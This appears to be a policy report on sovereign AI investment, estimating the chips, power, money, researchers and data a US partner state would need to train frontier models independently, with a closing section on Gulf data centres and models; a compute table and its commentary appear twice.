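# Sovereign AI investment and whether US partner states could become independent centres of frontier AI development

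## What sovereign AI means and where frontier development happens now

Sovereign AI is government-backed investment in domestic computing capacity, AI models or data to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that about one country in three now has a project of this kind. Investment is much more concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the publicly disclosed total, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the overview to CNAS's index of projects. That total includes both announced plans and money already spent.

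Both are partner states, meaning countries other than China that cooperate with the United States on security or technology and get their advanced chips mainly from American firms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. An independent centre of frontier development is a state whose own developers can train models at or near the frontier, and keep doing so, without another state's permission. Becoming one is the most ambitious goal a partner state could have, and much of what governments announce as sovereign AI aims lower.

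### From chips to a working model

Modern AI runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the annual AI Index, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 60%. Nvidia does not manufacture the chips itself, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into machines, and a data centre powers, cools and connects thousands of these machines.

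Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips, operations or megawatts of power. To add up chips of different strengths, they often convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Stanford HAI estimated that the world total had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Many users of compute rent time from a hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that runs cloud data centres at very large scale, and never buy a chip. So the country where a chip is located, the company that owns it and the developer that uses it may be three different parties. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, therefore distinguishes between how much compute there is, who owns it and who uses it.

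To train a model, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, feeds it text in batches, and changes the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The final numbers are the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, in it.

The Korean telecoms company SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 for a government programme. According to CNAS, the main training phase used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. The training text contained roughly 10 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) at each step. A common rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, so one pass through the text would take about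 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference is running the finished model for users, and it also needs chips for as long as the model is in use. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, as OpenAI does, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone with enough chips can run or modify. Modifying a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. A from-scratch model is trained without using anyone else's weights. Either kind may be presented as a national model, but only a from-scratch model shows that its developers could build one without starting from a foreign model.

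### What governments say they want

CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts material public investment into domestic compute, models or data. The definition doesn't require independence, so a national data centre filled with Nvidia chips and run by an American cloud company qualifies. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

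The same index sorts the motives into four categories, which often overlap. Security covers protecting sensitive data and having access to advanced AI for defence and intelligence. The economic category covers investment, jobs and productivity. Another category is language and culture. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 contradicted the South Korean government's position by describing the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that this answer spurred Korean efforts to develop national models.

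Autonomy is the motive most directly related to independence. SK Telecom, in its technical report on A.X K1, cites the need to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models", and a Spanish minister praised his government's AI work for boosting the technological independence of Spain and Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists soft power as a motive, with Singapore as its main example.

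These motives call for very different purchases. A government that wants a chatbot with good Korean or Arabic can fine-tune an open-weight model and run it on a modest number of local chips. One that wants its officials' data to stay in the country needs a local data centre and a suitable contract. Autonomy is harder to achieve, and analysts who have studied it mostly advise governments to aim for something less than full autonomy. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) judge that almost no country could feasibly control every layer, from minerals to applications, and recommend "managed interdependence". Stanford FSI's memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, prefers the term "AI agency", meaning the ability to carry out choices in line with national interests.

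A state that is not self-sufficient in every layer may still be able to train frontier models without permission. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that most states could control inference, deployment, data and governance, but could not train models at the leaders' pace.

### The case that vendors are selling the label

Some critics think the companies that profit from sovereign AI have had too much influence on its vocabulary. In November 2023 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Paris audience that every region and every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Nvidia launched its programme under that name three months later. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) call Huang and Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the term. They cite reports that sovereign AI brings in roughly $30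 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. They also see a commercial reason for Nvidia to promote it, because the hyperscalers, its biggest customers, are designing their own chips and Nvidia wants other buyers.

Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. This definition suits Nvidia's commercial interests, since it sells infrastructure. Yew and colleagues compare it with the way Aramco, when it was still an American company, presented its Saudi oil business as a "partnership" in nation-building. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the oil companies came to take a resource out of the country, while the AI companies come to sell one. They argue that a host country may end up with the symbols of control while the foreign firm keeps actual control.

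This is usually called "sovereignty washing", and the criticism has merit when applied to the products themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues find that a country which builds everything on Nvidia would have to rewrite its code extensively to move to AMD or Intel, which are also American companies. They also find that the products meet real needs by keeping government records in the country and giving some local developers their first access to GPUs.

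The critique is less convincing as an explanation of why governments want sovereign AI. CNAS lists 16 governments with projects in 2023, before Nvidia's programme existed, though CNAS applied the "sovereign AI" label afterwards. The Dokdo dispute also arose independently of Nvidia. Vendors more plausibly influence what governments buy, since 80% of the new projects in the first half of 2026 included infrastructure.

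### How concentrated frontier development is

According to CNAS, the United States and China together host 90% of the compute for building and running frontier AI, and companies from the two countries have built virtually all of the top-ranked models.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate based on Epoch AI data for May 2025, which put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large GPU clusters in the United States and 15% in China. The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of global cluster performance. Epoch AI considered the overall distribution broadly representative but has since retired the database. In October 2026 it published a new estimate based on customs records and domestic production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* now attributes 72% of AI compute since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, or 82% together.

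The 90% and 82% estimates use different methods, so the gap between them is not evidence of a fall. China's share is also uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute China had. Neither figure measures frontier work specifically, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A fair reading of the two figures is between 80 and 90% of AI compute of all kinds.

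Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute may be abroad, so a partner state's share by location can include machines owned by an American company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Germany, Japan and France, long-standing leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

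For models, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, offers a rough test. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about fifty times the estimate for A.X K1 above. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that threshold to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. It treats France and Canada as the boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere both train and release general-purpose models. By outside estimates, neither company had trained a model above the threshold by 30 July 2026. Because the threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, a company that crosses it in 2028 may still be well behind.

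### Four positions a state can hold

A state that hosts data centres run by foreign companies gets construction work, some tax revenue and legal jurisdiction over the building, and it can insist that citizens' data stay in the country. OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for governments, works largely this way. Meinhardt and colleagues describe it as selling access to AI capabilities rather than ownership. The customer can adapt the models to local needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. An American operator also remains under American jurisdiction when it runs data centres abroad. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will go to court to fight any order to suspend service, which suggests that such an order could reach them.

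Owning compute is a stronger position, because a government or national company that has bought its own chips decides who uses them and for what. But buying advanced chips can require an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues these licences. Its rules sort countries into groups that determine how easily each may receive controlled goods, and group A:5 contains the most favoured partners. Export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Owners also have to keep buying new chips, because a cluster that is impressive today will be ordinary in a few years. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology.

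Some states train their own models, which outsiders cannot easily take away because weights on a domestic server keep working whatever happens to a licence or contract. But every from-scratch national model in the CNAS index lags far behind the frontier, and training the next one will again require chips from abroad.

The remaining position is to train frontier models, and keep training them, without needing anyone's permission. This requires far more chips, power, money and skilled people than the other positions. A strict reading might exclude the United States, whose developers rely on a factory in Taiwan. But the United States controls chokepoints of its own in chip design, cloud services and models, which it can use to respond to pressure. A partner state that only buys from the same supply chain has much less leverage.

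Hosting data centres is often mistaken for this kind of independence. Both are called "sovereign", and announcements of new data centre capacity sound like national capability regardless of who controls it. The confusion also comes partly from older debates, which focused mainly on where data was located. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) separates data sovereignty (jurisdiction over personal and government data) and cloud sovereignty (hosting location and access control) from sovereign AI, which also includes the ability to adapt models and run them with some autonomy. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that judging sovereignty by where data is stored can overestimate actual control, which depends on ownership, supply chains and the physical location of the compute.

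### Two worries about the same dependence

Washington wants its partners to build on American technology and to keep needing it. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, and gives this reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The worry is that a partner equipped this way will acquire the chips, experience and money to do without its American suppliers. CSET comes close to expressing this worry when it advises the United States to keep US-aligned systems "hard to replace". Stanford FSI is more direct, writing that an attempt to create an independent set of AI technologies "could be viewed as a challenge to U.S. national security" and that Washington might respond with separate bilateral deals to thwart it. Both are outside experts' interpretations of American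 interests, so they are weaker evidence of the worry than an official statement would be.

Partner states' worry about losing access is easier to document. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, even from an ally. They wrote after a US licensing directive of June 2026 had led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. According to Stanford FSI, the reaction abroad focused more on an American "kill switch" than on the dangerous capabilities at issue. CNAS attributes the growing number of countries that train models from scratch to fear of a cut-off. Companies can also withdraw on their own, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain.

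The partners fear a power that Washington already has and has used. Washington fears losing it, which would require at least one partner to become able to train frontier models without US permission. No partner can do that now. But partners have more reason to try each time Washington uses this power, and a visible attempt would give Washington another reason to withhold chips.

| Hardware, run for 100 days at 35% utilisation | GPUs | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
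|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 "GB300s", counted as GPUs | 35,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 times |
| 35,000 "GB300s", counted as superchips | 70,000 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 times |
| 200 MW site, at 235 MW per 100,000 GPUs | 85,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 times |
| 200 MW site, at 180 MW per 100,000 GPUs | 111,000 | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 times |
| 200 MW site, at 130 MW per 100,000 GPUs | 154,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 times |

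A 200 MW site, which is modest by current standards, could in principle train a model on the scale of the largest known run of 2025. The frontier has probably moved a long way since then, but there are no reliable public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, and in September Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Even for older models, some estimates are little more than guesses. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

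## What a country needs to train a frontier model by itself

Training a frontier model requires chips, electricity, money, researchers, training data and practical experience. A rich state can buy some of these within months, but others take years or depend on a foreign government's consent. The amounts needed depend mostly on the size of the training run, which two short formulas can estimate.

### Two ways to measure a training run

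One formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that they reach.

The other formula is the rule of thumb already applied to A.X K1, and it counts only the parameters that the model uses at each step:

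training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the parameters, according to *Distillation Remains Unstoppable, Threatening Frontier Moats*, a set of technical notes.

Both formulas estimate the same quantity, so analysts use whichever one they have numbers for. SK Telecom published the size of A.X K1 and the amount of text it was trained on, so analysts can use the second formula. American companies publish neither figure for their best models, so outsiders usually have to base their estimates on the chips.

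### A worked example

Suppose a state runs 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class processors (GPUs) for 100 days at 35% utilisation. Each GPU has a realistic peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That is half the speed Nvidia lists, which is 360 petaFLOPS for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU. SuperX's *NVIDIA GB300*, a server vendor's specification sheet, marks the listed speed as "sparse", meaning that it relies on a shortcut that skips half the arithmetic. Training doesn't normally use this shortcut.

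It's also easy to miscount the processors. For the previous generation, Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a "superchip" made of one CPU and two GPUs, and the GB300 rack has the same two-to-one ratio. So one "GB300" can mean one GPU or two. The example counts GPUs, which makes 35,000 processors about 486 racks. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

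By the second formula, this is enough compute to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on one pass through about 44 trillion tokens. It is more than a hundred times the estimate for A.X K1 and roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI).

The 35% utilisation rate is an assumption, and perhaps a cautious one. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. Combined with the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, this implies about 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Either xAI achieved unusually high utilisation, or it used faster low-precision arithmetic for part of the run, or one of the estimates is wrong. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest on vague company statements.

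Governments often announce the size of data centres in megawatts instead of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, partly from a consultancy's figures, that 100,000 GPUs need roughly 130 to 180 MW. At that rate, a 200 MW site could hold between 111,000 and 154,000 GPUs.

That range fits the older H100 better than the GB300. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed 700 watts per chip, about double that with the rest of the hardware included, and a fifth more for cooling and power conversion. This comes to about 170 MW per 100,000 H100s at peak. The GB300's GPU draws up to 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, so 100,000 of them could use 140 MW before counting other hardware, cooling or power conversion.

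Prices give a better guide to how many GPUs a site can hold. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per GB200 rack. These figures imply that 100,000 GPUs need about 235 MW, so a 200 MW site would hold about 85,000 GB200 GPUs. It would hold somewhat fewer GB300s, which have the same 16-bit speed but draw more power.

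| Hardware, run for 100 days at 35% utilisation | GPUs | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 "GB300s", counted as GPUs | 35,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 times |
| 35,000 "GB300s", counted as superchips | 70,000 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 times |
| 200 MW site, at 235 MW per 100,000 GPUs | 85,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 times |
| 200 MW site, at 180 MW per 100,000 GPUs | 111,000 | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 times |
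| 200 MW site, at 130 MW per 100,000 GPUs | 154,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 times |

So a 200 MW site, which is modest by current standards, could in principle train a model on the scale of the largest known run of 2025. The frontier has probably moved well beyond that, but there are no reliable public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, and in September Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Some estimates for older models are also little more than guesses. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

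Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued since Grok 4's release in July 2025, a rough guess is that the largest run is now around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 20 times the worked example. A 100-day run of that size would need about 650,000 GB300-class processors and 1.5 gigawatts of power.

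This could be an overestimate, because the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waited for better chips and methods would do better.

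### Chips

A country with the money can buy 35,000 processors quickly if the US government licenses the export. Such an order, about 88,000 H100-equivalents, is small for this market. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But a country ordering 650,000 processors would be competing with the hyperscalers for scarce supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025.

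A developer can also rent its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. Renting is faster than building, but it lets the owner of the chips, or any government with authority over that owner, stop the training run.

Washington can withhold chips by refusing a licence, and Nvidia can put other customers first. Neither has much control over chips that a state already has, but those soon become outdated. According to Epoch AI's November update, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. The leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, and the largest now has 1.5 million.

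The worked example also understates how many chips a developer needs, because it covers only the final run. Developers use far more compute on experiments and other research. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the only three companies it could check. In theory, a follower should need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked. MiniMax's spending is consistent with that, but Z.ai's is not.

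The leading companies' total capacity is therefore a better measure of what a serious competitor needs. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 five leading American developers each used between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, including chips that served users. That is 7 to 20 times as many as in the worked example.

### Power

Unlike most other inputs, electricity is mostly within a state's own control, but building still takes time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's latest estimate is about two years. A government that can approve land, power plants and grid connections quickly might match the faster end of that range.

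Cheap electricity gives a country only a small cost advantage. Epoch AI's model puts the yearly cost of a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment at about $8.5 billion, with the cost of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. On the model's assumptions, electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of that, or 7%. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that European industry pays about twice the American price for power, which adds to the cost of every training run, but by this arithmetic it adds less than a tenth. The main advantage a state with spare power can offer is speed, if developers elsewhere are waiting for a grid connection.

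### Capital

The final training run is fairly cheap for a government. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's cost $490 million. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of such runs has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020, a pace that would take the largest past $1 billion by 2027. The November 2026 update still gives a growth rate of 3.5 times a year.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds a slower rate. The cost of the most expensive known training run in Epoch AI's database has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, which is only about a doubling each year. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, because the record can rise only when someone has enough information to estimate a new model's cost.

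The data centres cost much more. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at nearly $40 billion per gigawatt. Other estimates range from $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because people measure different things. Epoch AI's 2025 figure was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole site, since cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity. Nvidia has said $50–60 billion, though Bernstein thinks Nvidia had more expensive future chips in mind. In 2026 Digital Citizen reported that data centres using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of hardware, could cost $47 billion per gigawatt.

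At Bernstein's prices, the 35,000 processors and the buildings to house them would cost about $2.9 billion. The 1.5 gigawatts guessed for a current frontier run would cost around $53 billion. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the guess is at least not absurd.

A state also has to keep paying. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site ranges from about $7 billion if the chips last seven years to $13 billion if they last three. A state trying to stay at the frontier should budget for something like the higher figure. Only the richest partner states could afford this, but nobody else can easily withhold a state's own money. A case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth, even for a private company.

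### Researchers

A state that can pay for the data centre can probably pay for the staff, so salaries are not the main difficulty. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at between a quarter and a half of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on everything else combined, including salaries.

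Finding experienced researchers is much harder. Few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them already have very well-paid jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state starting with little capability doesn't have the research workforce and cannot hire one "at national scale".

This is probably right about a whole workforce, but a single laboratory needs only one good team. xAI is the best evidence that money can assemble one quickly. Musk launched it in 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But xAI hired in the United States, where most of the people it wanted already lived, and it needed no export licence. A partner state has to persuade the same people to move abroad, or open an office in California, where its key staff would be under American jurisdiction.

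Migration may be shifting in the partners' favour. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Some of the people who would have moved there are presumably available to other countries, but the figure doesn't show how many of them have frontier experience, which is scarce.

Most hires of AI researchers from abroad don't need any government's approval, so the US government can't withhold researchers as easily as chips. But a laboratory that depends on a few dozen such recruits can lose its capability if a rival makes them a better offer, even if it owns its building.

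### Data

Text for the first stage of training is the easiest input to get. Longterm Wiki, citing Epoch AI's research, puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens, which developers could exhaust between 2026 and 2032. The worked example uses 44 trillion tokens, about 15% of that stock. Much of this text is on the public internet, and a state could also give its own developers access to archives that foreign companies can't use.

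Later stages of training need different material, such as worked solutions, software tasks that a computer can grade, and records of how people use the product. Companies with many users collect some of this material as people use their products, but a new national laboratory has no equivalent source.

One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, says this can produce a comparable model with a fraction of the compute. But the better model's owner can try to detect and block it, so a state that relies on distilling American models still depends on American companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation and hiring probably can't make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

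### Accumulated know-how

Some problems appear only in very large training runs. One of these, described in the technical notes cited above for the second formula, reportedly slowed the training of GPT-4. Thousands of chips have to add their results together after each step. If they do this in 16-bit numbers, the running total becomes so large that small contributions are rounded away. The error doesn't average out over time. A team that has only trained on a few hundred chips may never have seen it. According to the notes, new bugs of this kind are likely at each new scale.

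A state can get this experience only by hiring people who have it or by running large jobs, some of which will fail. Having the chips is not enough. SpaceXAI has the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but the top three models in Epoch AI's September ranking came from OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceXAI also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, though there are ordinary commercial reasons to do that.

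Know-how does leak between laboratories. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, and the others work out what it did and catch up. Egan gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and came out a little more than four months after it. Many people believe DeepSeek learned from OpenAI, through distillation or just through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. But DeepSeek already had a strong team that could use what it learned, and a new laboratory would take longer.

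### Last year's model keeps getting cheaper

Although training a frontier model is becoming more expensive, the cost of matching an existing one falls quickly. Egan cites research, as do Woodward and Rogoyski, which finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Since a dollar also buys 49% more chip performance each year, the cost of matching a given model should fall by about three-quarters annually. On those trends, a model as capable as Grok 4, which cost $490 million in 2025, would cost around $120 million a year later.

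In Woodward and Rogoyski's own example, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026, which is probably a slower decline than fourfold a year. At either rate, a determined state with the necessary people can afford to build a model equivalent to the previous year's frontier models.

A country may not need to train its own frontier model, because it can download a better model than the one it would build. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. That is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier moves about 14 points a year, so a state that spends billions to match last year's best model could end up well behind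 a free one.

The gap is larger than average in some fields. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivals Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported. British and American government evaluators then tested its hacking ability. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious type of break-in on any of 41 recent software flaws, while the best closed models did on about 20. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

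These lags also measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which depends on the chips and staff it will have. Moonshot's four-month lag is therefore weak evidence of how soon a laboratory in a partner state could get as close to the frontier.

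### Does last year's model make a state independent?

There is a reasonable case for being able to build last year's model, because a state that can do so can't be left with nothing, whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Most government work doesn't need the best model, and neither does much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs or deciding what to patch first. A trailing capability may be enough for a government whose main fear is being suddenly cut off from foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski accept most of this but call such a capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better.

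To count as an independent centre, a state must also be able to keep going without permission. If the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of 2.8 a year, matching the frontier of a year ago takes about one-fourteenth of the leaders' current compute. On the rough guess of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for today's largest run, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than 35,000 GB300-class processors could do in 100 days. The cost in the worked example is therefore roughly the cost of matching last year's frontier model.

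But to stay one year behind the leaders, the state must also increase the compute used in its training runs fivefold a year. The leaders' effective training compute doubles about 3.8 times a year, with 2.3 of those doublings coming from larger runs and 1.5 from better methods. If the state's supply of new chips stopped, it would gain only the 1.5 from better methods. Its lag would then grow by about seven months every year, from one year to more than two and a half after three years. The lag would grow faster still if the state learned the new methods later than the leaders did.

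By that test, a state that needs American chips to build next year's model is not independent, even if it can already build last year's. Its existing capability is a useful reserve but loses value over time. Relying on open weights doesn't make a state independent either, because another company has to keep publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its companies' future models and that the United States has considered limiting access to Chinese ones.

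### Which input runs out first

Money, electricity and data are unlikely to be the first obstacles for a rich partner state. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* argues that the "free world" has the energy, capital and talent to win. But that group includes the United States, and the paper's argument relies on a model of where data centres make financial sense, so it doesn't show that any one partner could train a frontier model alone.

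The remaining limits are chips and people, and which is tighter depends on how ambitious the state is. For a run like the worked example, people are the tighter limit. One licence and about $3 billion would cover the hardware, but the state would still need people who know how to use it. At the scale of today's frontier, chips are the tighter limit. The state would need several hundred thousand processors, then many more a year or two later, and each order would need a new American decision.

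DeepSeek has the people to train a frontier model but can't get the chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that its problem was never money but the ban on advanced chip shipments. A Gulf state could have the opposite problem if chips arrive under licence before it has a team that can use them well. It can work on that skills shortage itself, by hiring and by letting its engineers learn from failed large training runs for a few years, but it has no similar way to reduce its dependence on the licence.

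## The Gulf states' data centres and models

Three Gulf states are spending oil and gas money on AI, with different results so far. The United Arab Emirates is building a large data-centre campus for American companies and has a university that trains models from scratch. Saudi Arabia is aiming for gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but the hardware it is known to be running uses a few tens of megawatts at most. Qatar is mainly an investor.

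### Who does what in the UAE

Most large Emirati AI projects involve G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. He also chairs the government's AI council, so it's hard to separate state policy from company strategy.

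G42's data-centre arm, Khazna, builds data centres and rents out space in them. Another unit, Core42, runs GPUs and sells time on them. It operates in American and African data centres as well as Khazna's, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a site in New York state from 18 to 60 MW. An Emirati company controls the compute at that site, but the compute is under American jurisdiction.

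MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but does not train models itself.

Two research institutions do most of the model development. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory, makes the Falcon models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models through its Institute of Foundation Models, which it set up in May 2025. Core42 has a bilingual Arabic and English model called Jais.

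### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for G42 to build 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles and operate them with several American companies. The compute was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", which could use it to serve the nearly half of humanity living within 3,200 km. The campus was therefore planned mainly to host American companies.

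The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Khazna is developing the first 200 MW, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Epoch AI's directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Oracle may also own some, because reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

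Under the wider US-UAE deal, American companies get most of the chips. SemiAnalysis reports that G42 keeps 20% for its own cloud and data centres. If Epoch AI is right about Stargate UAE, OpenAI will use G42's chips there, so Emirati developers such as MBZUAI's laboratory will have access to less than that 20%.

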